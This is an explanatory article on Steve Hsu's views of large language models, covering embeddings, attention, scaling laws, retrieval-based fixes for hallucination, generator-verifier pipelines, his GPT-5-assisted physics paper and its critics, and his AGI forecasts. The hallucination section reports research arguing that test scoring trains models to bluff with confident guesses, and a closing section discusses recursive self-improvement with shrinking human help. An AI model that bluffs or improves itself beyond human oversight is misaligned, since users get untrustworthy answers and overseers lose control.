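# Steve Hsu on scaling, large language models and the arrival of AGI

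## Who is Steve Hsu, and how does he explain large language models?

Steve Hsu (born 1966) is an American theoretical physicist at Michigan State University who also writes and speaks about artificial intelligence. His research covers quantum field theory, black holes and computational genomics, and he was the university's vice-president for research from 2012 to 2020, according to Salzburg Global's *Stephen Hsu*. He started the blog Information Processing in 2004 and moved it from Blogspot to Substack in May 2024, as Hsu (2024) announced in *Information Processing (this blog) has moved to Substack!*. He also hosts the podcast Manifold, where he has made most of his longer statements about AI. He argues that large language models are powerful and that engineers can fix their faults. He has a financial stake in these claims because he co-founded SuperFocus.ai, which sells businesses AI systems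 that run on such models. He also advises venture capital and other investment firms, according to his biography in Manifold's *About*, and TCV's *Steve Hsu* lists him as an executive adviser to that investment firm since 2024.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text to predict the next word or word fragment. Its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training; OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text. Post-training then adjusts it with worked examples, human feedback or scored tasks. Hsu explained LLMs to general listeners in February 2023, in Manifold's *ChatGPT, LLMs, and AI*, and to theoretical physicists at Oxford in a lecture he released that May, *Artificial Intelligence & Large Language Models*. Both times he discussed the geometry of meaning before turning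 to training.

### Concepts as points in a space

An LLM begins by turning words into lists of numbers. Each list, called an embedding, is a vector that gives the word's position in a space with one dimension for each number. A position in a room takes three numbers, while Hsu puts the figure for the LLMs of 2023 at about 10,000. Words and phrases with similar meanings are close together in this space. In Hsu's examples at Oxford, "canine companions say" is close to "woof" and "feline friends say" is close to "meow". The animal noises form a loose group, and "a quarterback throws a football" is far from all of them.

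Directions in the space carry meaning too. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The computer scientist Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues found this, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) describes the usual test for this kind of regularity, which estimates the displacement between one pair of words, such as "debug" and "debugging", and checks whether it also works for other pairs. The regularity is real, though weaker than the famous example suggests. Test programs normally exclude the three input words as answers, and without that rule the nearest word to "king minus man plus woman" is often "king". Hsu himself calls the space only approximately linear. Addition ignores order, so A + B + C equals B + C + A, but the order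 of words in a sentence affects its meaning.

Hsu goes beyond this standard account by claiming that LLMs work in roughly the same space as human minds, and that training has uncovered this space automatically. His main evidence is Chinese writing. A child who knows one thousand to a few thousand characters can start reading a newspaper, and Hsu treats each character as standing for roughly one concept. He also says that a simplified English for wartime use needed only about a thousand words, with "big cat" for "tiger". He concludes that human thought has a few thousand primitives and a concept space with perhaps a few thousand dimensions, or 5,000 to 7,000 for a highly educated person.

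However, the number of primitives need not equal the number of dimensions. Ten thousand words fit comfortably into a space of 300 dimensions. According to course notes from the University of Toronto, 300 once looked like enough for word vectors, whereas the very large models use more than 12,000. Engineers choose the number of dimensions before training starts, and Hsu told the Oxford audience that they could just as well go to 30,000. Chinese characters are also awkward primitives, because the everyday word for "thing", *dongxi*, joins the characters for "east" and "west". One of the physicists asked whether the 10,000 might be an artefact of the sentences in the training data. Hsu answered that he believed the models were uncovering the geometry of human thought. That is a conjecture about brains, and he offered no brain measurements to support it.

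The phrase goes back to his blog post *Toward a Geometry of Thought* (2016), in which Hsu estimated that human concept space has only about 1,000 dimensions. He supported the figure with a passage from Gideon Lewis-Kraus's *New York Times Magazine* article on Google's translation system, part of which also appears in *At the core of statistical machine translation, and other things (Google)* (2016), a post on another blog. By 2023 his estimate had grown severalfold along with the size of the vectors engineers were using, although a fixed property of human thought should not change with vector size.

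The 2016 post holds up better on what Hsu thought was the important news: a program could now automatically extract a representation of meaning from ordinary text, without anyone writing down rules of grammar. Two months later, in *The Future of Thought, via Thought Vectors* (2017), he called this one of the most promising directions in AI and expected significant progress in five to ten years. He quoted a 2015 talk by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who proposed turning each sentence of a document into a "thought vector" and then training a system on the sequence of vectors until it could reason as people do. ChatGPT came out less than six years after Hsu's post, so his forecast was good, but the mechanism turned out differently. The translation systems Hsu described compressed a whole sentence into one vector, while an LLM keeps a separate vector for every word fragment and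 revises all of them at each layer.

### Prediction and attention

Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word, and training adjusts its parameters so that those probabilities match real text as closely as possible. On Manifold, Hsu argued that a network can only do this simple task well, across roughly all the English text on the internet, by encoding grammar, facts and the relations between concepts. He guessed that an LLM memorises at least hundreds of gigabytes of information. That looks too high, because GPT-3's parameters fill only 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the model needs them for everything else it does as well. Training also rewards plausible text whether or not it is true. Hsu attributes hallucination to this, the invention of false statements that his company set out to suppress. He gave post-training much of the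 credit for ChatGPT's advantage over earlier GPT models, in particular reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to adjust the model.

The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and here the transformer comes in, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its central step is attention. For every pair of positions *i* and *j* in the text, the network computes how much the word at *j* should count in the new vector for the word at *i*. If *x_i* and *x_j* are the two vectors, then

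weight(*i*, *j*) ∝ exp( (*Q x_i*) · (*K x_j*) / √*d* )

where *Q* and *K* are matrices that training sets, the dot multiplies two vectors into a single number, and *d* is the length of the vectors *Q x_i* and *K x_j*. The network scales the weights for each *i* so that they add up to one, multiplies each by *V x_j*, where *V* is a third matrix, and adds up the results. One such set of matrices is an attention head. Hsu's round numbers for a model like GPT-3 are a hundred layers and a hundred heads.

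Someone in the Oxford audience asked what *Q* and *K* achieve, since if both were the same rotation *R*, the dot product would not change: (*R x_i*) · (*R x_j*) = *x_i* · *x_j*. Hsu replied that they are not rotations and that each picks out the part of a vector that matters to that head. He suggested that in "big cat", *Q* might extract size from one word and *K* the kind of object from the other, but added that this example might be quite wrong and that the inner workings were a mystery to him too. He recommended studying a trained network as one would study the brain of a dead alien, for instance by disabling parts of it and watching what changes.

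His sketch needs two corrections. The formula above doesn't account for word order, though Hsu presented attention as the way to handle it. If the earlier words swap places and keep their vectors, the sum stays the same. The 2017 design handles order separately, by adding a position signal to each word's vector. Attention is also only part of each layer. After it, every vector passes through a small, ordinary network of the older kind, and in GPT-3 these networks hold about two thirds of the parameters. Hsu referred to them as "layer connections" and spoke of *Q*, *K* and *V* as though they were nearly everything that OpenAI had paid to train.

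### Can a network learn everything learnable?

Before turning to language models, Hsu told the physicists that neural networks can efficiently learn almost any function of many variables. A function here is any rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as pixels to the label "cat" or a protein's chemical sequence to its shape. He concluded that people can now build machines that are "probably good enough to learn almost everything that's learnable about our universe". He called the underlying idea a heuristic and did not claim that anyone had proved it. The idea relies on the universe being compressible. Physicists can print the Standard Model, their theory of elementary particles, on a T-shirt, and if such short rules generate the phenomena people see, a network with enough data might recover them.

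Hsu bases part of his argument on theorems about expressiveness. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, and researchers have worked out how this power grows with depth (the number of layers) and width (the number of neurons in a layer). *On the expressive power of deep neural networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) does this for networks with random weights. These results are solid, but they establish less than Hsu needs. They guarantee that some setting of the parameters gives the right function. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024) that whether training will find that setting is a separate question.

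A small example shows the difference between representing a rule and learning it. A grid of three by three black or white pixels allows 512 pictures, and there are 2^512, or about 10^154, ways of sorting those pictures into two classes. A simple table with 512 entries can represent any of them. But someone who has seen the correct class of 511 pictures knows nothing about the last, unless the classes follow a pattern and the learner favours patterns of that sort. Even a compressible rule can be infeasible to learn. A modern cipher with a fixed 256-bit key is a very short rule that a modest network could compute, but cryptographers design ciphers so that nobody can feasibly recover the rule from examples. Rules found in nature may be easier to learn. Deep learning's record suggests that they often are, but no theorem guarantees it.

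LLMs are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, like a ball rolling downhill. Hsu argues that dips where the ball could get stuck are rare in high dimensions, though researchers in the 1980s and 1990s feared it would settle in a shallow one far above the lowest valley. A flat point traps the ball only if the ground rises in every direction. If each of *n* directions were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the rest, the chance of that would be 1 in 2^*n*. For a hundred directions that is less than one in 10^30, and an LLM has billions. Hsu told a story from the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, whose group once blamed such dips for a failing program and later found an ordinary bug.

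The physicists were not satisfied, because a liquid that cools into glass also has a vast number of dimensions, yet never reaches its lowest-energy state, the crystal. Hsu suggested that physical systems have special symmetries which generic networks lack. His questioner replied that spin glasses, magnetic materials with random internal forces, have almost no symmetries and get stuck even more easily. Hsu then appealed to observation, saying that training sometimes slows down but researchers do not see it stop for good. This is the better argument, because no general theorem rules out bad dips. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) shows that they can occur.

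The most rigorous result on his list is the neural tangent kernel. If a network is extremely wide and starts from random parameters *w*₀, each parameter has to move only slightly during training, and the output stays close to a linear function of those movements:

*f*(*x*, *w*) ≈ *f*(*x*, *w*₀) + ∇*f*(*x*, *w*₀) · (*w* − *w*₀)

Here ∇*f* lists how strongly the output responds to each parameter. With a squared-error measure, the landscape is then shaped like a bowl, so it has no low points other than the true minimum. According to a theorem in lecture slides from the University of Washington, gradient descent gets close to the lowest possible error in polynomial time when the width is a suitable polynomial in the number of training examples, so the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

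The proofs require very wide networks. The number of neurons must grow at least as the sixth power of the number of training examples, according to *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, so a thousand examples would require something like 10^18 neurons. Hsu warned his audience that real models might not train in this regime. *The Mean-Field View of Deep Learning* describes it as "lazy" learning and questions whether it captures how practical networks form useful features. The theorem also concerns error on the training data, and low error there does not ensure low error on new data. Asked about pictures that a network misreads after a small, deliberate change, Hsu granted that a network can perform well on average and still fail badly in particular cases.

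The mathematics makes his claim less surprising but comes nowhere near proving it. The claim is also limited to what is "learnable", which makes it weaker than it sounds, because it is unsurprising that a machine can learn everything that machines like it can learn.

### Scaling laws

At Oxford Hsu mentioned scaling laws only in passing, as the sort of thing a physicist would ask about. They are the empirical side of the same question: how much does a model improve with more parameters, data and computing power? For computing power the simplest version is

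*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^*a*

where *L* is the prediction error, *C* the computing power that training uses, and *C*₀ and *a* are constants that researchers fit to measurements. With *a* = 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the error takes 2^20 times as much, roughly a millionfold. The curve is smooth and predictable, and it is very expensive to follow.

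Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published laws of this form in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, with some trends holding across more than seven powers of ten. They advised using most of any extra computing power to train larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of training computation, because it trained on over four times as much text. Hoffmann's team also estimated a minimum error that no model can get below, since the next word is never fully predictable. These results explain why companies were willing to pay for ever larger training runs in the years before Hsu's two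 talks.

Neither law predicts which abilities a model will have. The error is an average over every word fragment in the test text, and most of those are routine, such as a comma, the end of a common phrase or the second half of a name. The same 11% cut could come from better spelling, more facts about football or better algebra. Small gains in accuracy on each step of a task can also produce a large jump in success on the whole task. A model that gets each step of a calculation right 90% of the time will finish a twenty-step calculation without a mistake in about 12% of attempts; at 99% per step, the figure is 82%. Anyone who scored only the final answers would see the ability appear almost all at once while the prediction error fell gradually. Both papers also measured pre-training, so their curves leave out whatever post-training adds.

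## Can added memory and checking make language models reliable?

A model can predict text very well on average and still invent a quotation. At Oxford in 2023, Hsu showed what ChatGPT answered when asked what Einstein said about fools. The first sentence was a real Einstein remark about the world being a dangerous place, but ChatGPT had invented the second, about fools. Hsu put GPT-4's hallucination rate at 20 to 30%, based on a chart from OpenAI, and warned that a request for the physicist Freeman Dyson's five greatest papers could easily return three that do not exist, complete with journal titles.

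### Why models invent facts

In February of that year, on Manifold, Hsu blamed the training data, because internet text contains many false statements and the model learns them along with the true ones. At Oxford the same year, he blamed the training objective, which rewards plausible text. The second explanation covers more cases. For example, a model could attribute a quip about fools to Einstein because it sounds like him, even if nobody had misquoted him online.

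Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, developed this idea in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that a model would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true, because some facts follow no pattern. For example, a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model just after pre-training to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

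They also blame a later stage, which Hsu's account leaves out. Most tests of LLMs give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are training them to bluff. Kalai's team proposes that test-setters announce a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and an answer that has probability *p* of being right earns on average

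*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

which is above zero only if *p* is above 0.75. Hsu treated hallucination as built into the LLM and looked for a cure in the software around it. If Kalai's team is right, developers can remove part of the fault from the model itself by scoring it differently.

### One question's path through SuperFocus

Hsu's proposed solution to hallucination was also his company's product. He explained it in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Justin Grammens, *Solving the Hallucination Problem*, using the example of a phone customer who asks, "can I use this plan in Italy?" and how much it will cost.

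Before any customer writes in, the phone company provides its price tables, roaming rules and call-centre scripts. Software splits these into passages and stores each one with its embedding. When the question about Italy arrives, a small LLM breaks it into parts and finds the passages relevant to each part. Other code writes a prompt containing those passages and an instruction to use only them. A large LLM such as GPT-4 drafts the reply. A second small LLM then compares the draft with the documents and can send it back for revision, sometimes more than once. The customer reads that the plan includes roaming in Italy or, if no passage covers the point, that the system has no relevant information.

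At Oxford Hsu compared the large model to a brilliant *New Yorker* writer who sometimes works while high, and the small models to the magazine's editor and fact-checker. He distinguished this approach from fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters on a customer's material. He told Grammens that fine-tuning can teach a model the vocabulary of phone plans but does not stop it from making things up. Patrick Lewis and colleagues had already described the basic idea behind SuperFocus's approach in 2020, under the name retrieval-augmented generation. SuperFocus mostly added the engineering around it, including the checker at the end.

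To test the system, the company loaded a popular psychology textbook into the memory and asked the questions at the end of each chapter. The system had to answer correctly and, which was harder, leave out anything the large model remembered from elsewhere. The textbook says little about Jung's break with Freud, but novelists and playwrights have written a great deal about it, and an unrestrained LLM mixes in the fiction. Hsu reported success "99% plus of the time" at Oxford and "pretty close to a hundred percent" on Manifold, with collections of up to about 10,000 pages.

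These figures come from Hsu, who was selling the system, and he did not say in either talk how many questions were tested. A tester needs about 300 answers in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Chapter questions are also easier for such a system, because they are written to have answers in the chapter. A phone customer may ask about something that the documents leave out or contradict each other on. The memory is also "ground truth" only because the designer declares it to be. If last year's roaming charges are still in the folder, the system will quote them and pass its own fact-check.

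Similar products have done much worse in tests by outsiders. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues put over 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that draw on the companies' own law libraries. The tools hallucinated in 17 to 33% of cases. Some answers misstated the law, and others cited a real case that did not support the point. *Sufficient Context* (2025), by Hailey Joren and colleagues, examined what happens when the fetched passages do not contain the answer. Google's Gemma model answered wrongly about 10% of the time with no documents, and 66% of the time with documents that were on the subject but insufficient. The extra text seems to have made the model more likely to answer. Neither team tested SuperFocus, whose checker might have caught some of these errors. But the legal results bear on Hsu's 2023 prediction that narrow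 AIs "that don't hallucinate" would be part of the landscape within about five years, because the legal tools are a clear example of a narrow AI with a trusted library.

### Generators and verifiers

The SuperFocus checker compares a draft with documents, but no document contains the answer to a new mathematical problem, so a checker has to judge the reasoning itself. In a generator-verifier pipeline, one model instance writes a solution, a second instance with different instructions looks for errors, and the first revises its work in response. This repeats until the verifier finds no more errors or the user gives up. The instructions can be simple. In the verifier prompt he published for physics, Hsu takes only a few sentences to ask for a review of each equation and each step of reasoning.

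His favourite evidence is the work of Lin Yang, a computer scientist at UCLA whom he interviewed on Manifold. In his last episode of 2025, Hsu said that Yang had taken ordinary commercial models and, with about three pages of prompts for the different roles, got correct proofs for five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which is enough for a gold medal. With a single prompt and only their first answer counted, the same models would typically solve about one.

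The figure of five solved problems is correct. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, report it for each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. They compare this with baseline scores of 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, or roughly 13, 9 and 16 of the Olympiad's 42 points, which is equivalent to between one and a bit over two full solutions. The testing site MathArena obtained those baseline scores by generating 32 attempts at each problem and selecting the best. "About one" is therefore a fair guess for a single attempt, but the improvement over Huang and Yang's stronger baseline is closer to threefold than fivefold. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the competition, so they cannot have trained on its problems. GPT-5 came out afterwards, which makes its result weaker evidence.

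Hsu infers that most people who judge AI from one-shot use underrate it. A lawyer or accountant uploads a file, types a prompt, finds mistakes in the answer and concludes that the technology isn't ready, without having seen what the same model can do when other instances criticise its drafts. Hsu was right about mathematics in 2025, but his inference applies less easily to legal work, because a verifier needs outside facts to check a legal brief, whereas a proof contains everything needed to check it.

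Huang and Yang's claim that their pipeline is essential for turning the models' latent ability into rigorous proofs was already too strong by the end of the year. Hsu himself pointed to DeepSeek's 3.2 Speciale, which reached gold-medal level without outside scaffolding by reasoning at great length before it answered. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Nomos, which did very well on the 2025 Putnam, a hard American university contest, by writing many solutions in parallel and scoring them, with no rounds of criticism. The same survey includes DeepSeekMath-V2, whose developers trained a verifier and then a second verifier to check the first. Checking remained useful, but developers were moving it into the model and its training, as Hsu had predicted.

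How much a verifier helps depends on which errors it misses. Take an invented example in which the generator is right 30% of the time, and the verifier passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 27 right ones and 7 wrong ones get through, so 79% of the accepted answers are right. Now suppose that the verifier shares the generator's blind spots and passes half of the wrong answers. Then 27 right and 35 wrong ones get through, and only 44% of the accepted answers are right. In general the share is

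*p a* / (*p a* + (1 − *p*) *b*)

where *p* is the generator's success rate, and *a* and *b* are the fractions of right and wrong answers that the verifier passes. A second check as good as the first verifier, with errors independent of the first one's, would raise 79% to 97%. A second check that always agreed with the first would add nothing.

Hsu tried to make the checks independent by mixing GPT-5, Gemini and the Chinese model Qwen-Max. He treats persistent disagreement among them as a strong sign that an idea is bad, and agreement as a somewhat weaker sign that it is good. In one case, a model suggested borrowing theorems from axiomatic quantum field theory, a branch of physics he did not know well. Round after round, some verifiers accepted the idea and others rejected it. Hsu learned enough of the subject to judge, and decided that the suggestion was wrong because the theorems rest on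 assumptions that his problem probably violates. A detour like that can cancel out many hours of help. He compares the models to a "brilliant but unreliable genius colleague" who has read everything, fills the blackboard in seconds and makes both trivial and profound mistakes. He adds that one could trust a surprising analogy more if it came from a human genius. He thinks that experts can benefit from such a colleague, but that even a third- or fourth-year doctoral student using the models could easily produce "subtly wrong slop".

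### The physics paper and GPT-5's part in it

That detour happened during the project Hsu offers as his main demonstration. Quantum mechanics describes a system by its state, and the Schrödinger equation governs how the state changes. The equation is linear, meaning the sum of two solutions is also a solution. In the 1980s the Nobel laureate Steven Weinberg studied versions with a small added term that depends on the state and makes the equation nonlinear. Hsu (2025) argues in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* that such terms conflict with special relativity.

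His argument uses a formulation of quantum field theory by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger. Relativity allows many ways of slicing spacetime into successive moments, and predictions must not depend on the choice. Suppose one pushes a slice slightly forward at a place *x* and then at a place *y*, so far apart that no signal could have passed between them. Doing *y* first must give the same result. If *H* is the usual energy density and *N* the additional term, this requires, for every allowed state,

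[*H_x* + *N_x*, *H_y* + *N_y*] + *iħ*(*δ_y N_x* − *δ_x N_y*) = 0

The square bracket [*A*, *B*] stands for *AB* − *BA* and measures whether the order of two operations matters. The term *δ_y N_x* is the change in *N* at *x* caused by the push at *y*. In ordinary quantum mechanics *N* is zero, so only the bracket with the two *H*s remains.

Hsu applied the condition to three kinds of additional term. In Weinberg's kind, *N* at each place depends on the average value of some quantity at that same place. This satisfies the condition if operations at distant places commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Hsu argues that this assumption, called microcausality, no longer holds once the evolution depends on the state. The second kind depends on averages at other places and violates the condition outright. In the third, a model that the physicists David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran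 designed to respect causality, *N* depends only on averages in the past of each point. It also violates the condition, because the pasts of *x* and *y* overlap.

The idea of using this formulation came from GPT-5. While testing models on his old papers, Hsu asked GPT-5 to compare work on nonlinearity in ordinary quantum mechanics with work in field theory, such as a 2014 paper of his. The answer summarised the paper well and ended with an offer to sketch the Tomonaga–Schwinger version. Hsu accepted, and the next answer contained the equation above. GPT-5 also worked out the overlapping pasts in the Kaplan–Rajendran model, which a referee had asked about. Gemini and Qwen-Max got that calculation wrong at first and corrected it after several cycles of checking. Hsu says he checked the results himself.

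Hsu (2026) recounted in his summer episode that he submitted the paper to *Physics Letters B* under his own name and revealed GPT-5's part only after the journal had accepted it. He announced this in early December 2025 with a companion paper. In that paper and in his post *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, he wrote that the main idea "originated de novo from GPT-5". In the physics paper's acknowledgement, he described a smaller role for the AI models, which he used "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. His critics praised his openness, and the companion paper deserves that praise, but someone who read only the physics paper would not learn where its central idea came from.

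### The objections

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, first thought the paper was merely unnecessary, because Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown some 35 years earlier that nonlinear quantum mechanics allows faster-than-light signals. On 7 December he updated his post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), with a more serious charge, that the condition tests for the wrong thing. He explained in a technical note, *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the condition detects nonlocality, where what happens at one place depends directly on other places, rather than nonlinearity.

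| Theory | Nonlinear? | Local? | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary field theory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linear theory with a nonlocal term | No | No | No |
| Weinberg's kind | Yes | Yes | Yes, given microcausality |
| Averages at other places; Kaplan–Rajendran | Yes | No | No |

Oppenheim argues that the condition misses entanglement combined with measurement. Suppose Alice and Bob share two particles whose spins are always opposite, and the equation for Bob's particle contains a term that depends on its average spin. That average is zero at first. When Alice measures her particle and finds "up", Bob's becomes "down", its average spin jumps to −1 and its equation changes at once, however far away Bob is. Hsu's condition compares the order of two pushes to a slice and does not include a measurement like Alice's.

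Oppenheim then asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none of their reviews identified this problem until he pointed it out. Hsu had also run the finished work through Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's research assistant, which agreed with the results. This looks like the shared blind spot in the invented example. The three reviewing models came from different companies but were trained on much of the same physics, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three independent referees would have been.

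In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Peter Woit, who writes about physics and mathematics at Columbia University, adopted Oppenheim's verdict and called the paper nonsense. He gave no technical analysis. In the comments he added that Hsu is now an AI entrepreneur with a motive to sell the story that AI can do theoretical physics. Hsu does have that motive, but it doesn't affect whether the equation is right.

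Nirmalya Kajuri, a physicist in India, was kinder, writing in *AI's First Physics Paper* that he would have been impressed if one of his graduate students had come up with the idea, although Hsu's question had already pointed GPT-5 in a useful direction. He accepted Oppenheim's point about locality but still saw a use for the condition, since the nonlocality in the Kaplan–Rajendran model is well hidden and nobody had shown in print that the model breaks causality. He also noted that Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan proved in the 1990s that evolution between arbitrary slices does not generally work in the standard mathematical setting, even for the simplest field in more than two dimensions of spacetime. The paper's starting equation may therefore be ill-defined.

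Hsu replied to both men in the comments on their posts. He told Oppenheim that Kaplan and Rajendran believe they have escaped the Gisin–Polchinski argument. He added that their model fails his condition, so the condition may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. He told Kajuri that Torre and Varadarajan found an obstacle to evolution over large distances between slices, while his own condition concerns tiny pushes and could fail separately.

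In February 2026 the Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi went further than either, arguing in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (Diósi, 2026) that the central claim is false. He uses the standard method, in which the field operators evolve as they would without interactions, so they continue to commute at distant places. The additional terms then cancel, and a local nonlinear theory meets the condition. The theory still allows faster-than-light signals, but in his view they arise from measurement on entangled particles and do not depend on the slicing. He also faults Hsu for mixing two ways of describing change over time, one that evolves the state and one that evolves the operators.

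In the summer of 2026 Hsu said of the paper, "I think it's actually all correct", and blamed the hostility on the involvement of AI. Diósi's objection is about the physics and would apply equally if Hsu had thought of everything himself, though the use of AI may explain some angry posts. Oppenheim, Kajuri and Diósi all reject or doubt the same step, the claimed breakdown of microcausality in local theories, and without it the paper has no argument against Weinberg's kind of term. They differ on Weinberg's theory itself, which Oppenheim holds violates relativity, while Diósi says that it keeps relativity's independence of slicing and loses only causality.

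The Kaplan–Rajendran result is less settled. It does not depend on the disputed step, and Kajuri thinks it could be the paper's most important finding. Oppenheim thinks the model fails the test only because it is nonlocal, and that the older Gisin–Polchinski argument rules it out anyway. Kajuri does not know whether the condition can be put in another mathematical form that is compatible with Torre and Varadarajan's theorem. If it cannot, he writes, the paper is "doomed".

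## What does Hsu think drives AI progress, and when does he expect AGI?

Hsu has said since 2023 that an LLM alone would not be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He still names mostly the same missing pieces, but his view of how soon they might arrive has changed considerably.

### 2023: glued-together AGI first

At Oxford, Hsu told the physicists that existing data and computing power would easily produce superhuman ability in almost any narrow field. He expected engineers to reach AGI by attaching known parts to an LLM: a memory of everything a user had told it over the years, a planner, some goals, and control of things like email or a robot vacuum cleaner. He thought perfecting the combination would take "a few years", but gave no date.

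Later in 2023, on Manifold, Hsu gave a more specific forecast in a conversation with three engineers from SuperFocus. Within about five years, he expected systems that ordinary people would take for AGI, such as an assistant that remembers two years of dealings with one of the engineers, Ryan, knows his bank balance and tries to work out what makes him happy. "True" AGI would do all this inside one trainable network. Hsu thought that would need a breakthrough at least as big as the transformer and "could be easily 10, 20 years" away, a figure he called speculative. Another engineer, Rahul, said that choices engineers now make by hand, such as which memories to paste into a prompt, would become parameters set by training. Ryan bet that even true AGI would stay modular.

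The first half of this forecast looks right so far. The agents of 2026 are mostly LLMs inside ordinary software that supplies memory, tools and a plan, and they work on a task for hours. Ryan is also winning his bet so far.

The four men also discussed when people would let an LLM make decisions for them. Trading firms already let simple programs place huge bets with nobody checking. Hsu's test for LLMs was buying a microwave oven. A customer states the size of the gap above her stove, the AI picks a model, and she buys it without looking up the dimensions. If the AI is wrong, she loses an hour returning the oven, so she is betting roughly $100. Hsu thought this was close, and Ryan said that SuperFocus could build it already. They were talking about their own company's business, and a microwave is an easy case because the maker publishes its dimensions.

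### 2024: a slowdown, and a long wait

By the following summer, Hsu had spent weeks among AI researchers in California. In *AI Global Odyssey*, Hsu (2024) gave at least a 50% chance that the improvement from GPT-4 to the next generation would be smaller than the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A long-time Google researcher had put the chance at 70%. Money and chips were available, but good text was running out. Training sets already held trillions of word fragments, and the next tenfold increase would have to come from worse writing or from text generated by models.

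He was about half right. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model yet, was a modest improvement for its size. But by then the labs had found another source of gains in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Hsu left this out of his account of the data shortage.

In the same episode Hsu sided with Yann LeCun, who held that LLMs supply something like the brain's language centre and that AGI needs new architectures, or different ways of wiring the network. Finding one would take many experiments, some of them billion-dollar training runs, and Hsu could easily imagine the search taking another 20 or 30 years. When his friend Jim asked whether that was his estimate, Hsu answered that most of his probability was on having superintelligence "in 20 to 30 years", so by roughly 2044 to 2054. He seems to have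 meant that it would exist by then and could arrive earlier. He was sure that AI would be vastly better than people in many non-trivial ways within 10 to 20 years, but found it "kind of implausible" that AI would start improving itself in the next few years.

That is the closest he has come to giving a dated probability, and it is for superintelligence. For AGI, he has offered only the loose range he gave in 2023.

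### 2025: problems that a program can mark

At the end of 2025, Hsu predicted that rapid progress would continue in 2026 without slowing down, even though the labs could not easily increase their pre-training data tenfold again. He said he wouldn't be surprised if, by the end of that year, models were extremely good at mathematics and physics, and possibly at legal documents and financial statements.

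His main reason was reinforcement learning on synthetic data, which he illustrated with Mathematica, a program that does algebra and calculus by fixed rules and almost never gets them wrong. Suppose the program differentiates *x*² sin *x* and gets 2*x* sin *x* + *x*² cos *x*. A trainer can ask an LLM to integrate the result and reward the model if it recovers the original expression. The program can easily produce millions of such exercises, including ones with five or more steps. Hsu believed that such training explained why models had gone in a single year from unreliable to fairly reliable at the routine calculations physicists need. The model already had some grasp of what an integral was, and the exercises trained it to work carefully.

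The method needs a way to check answers, such as Mathematica for integrals. No program can check whether a lawyer has read a contract sensibly, which may be why Hsu said "possibly" about legal work. His second reason was that teams of agents, which generalise the generator-verifier pipeline, would bring gains beyond those from the models themselves.

### 2026: from mathematics to self-improvement

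In *State of AI, Summer 2026*, Hsu (2026) connected these gains to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and tests better versions of itself with less and less human help. His friend Jim had suggested in 2024 that everything would change once someone could give a program a large code base and tell it to improve the code. Hsu estimated that by the summer of 2026 AI was writing at least 90% of the code at the labs and many software companies. He did not think this was enough for RSI, because code isn't what holds models back. He had heard that the core program for training even a model with trillions of parameters may be only a few hundred lines long, since most of the work is matrix multiplication, which standard libraries handle.

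Hsu named two real bottlenecks, one of which is expert data. The labs pay professors, postdocs and other scientists to write out how they solve problems, and Hsu credited most of the models' recent progress in mathematics and physics to post-training on this material. He called the process "brute force-ish", but researchers at the labs told him that it was still producing gains. Hsu has friends in this business, and he opened the episode with a recruitment notice for Mechanize, which builds training environments for the top labs.

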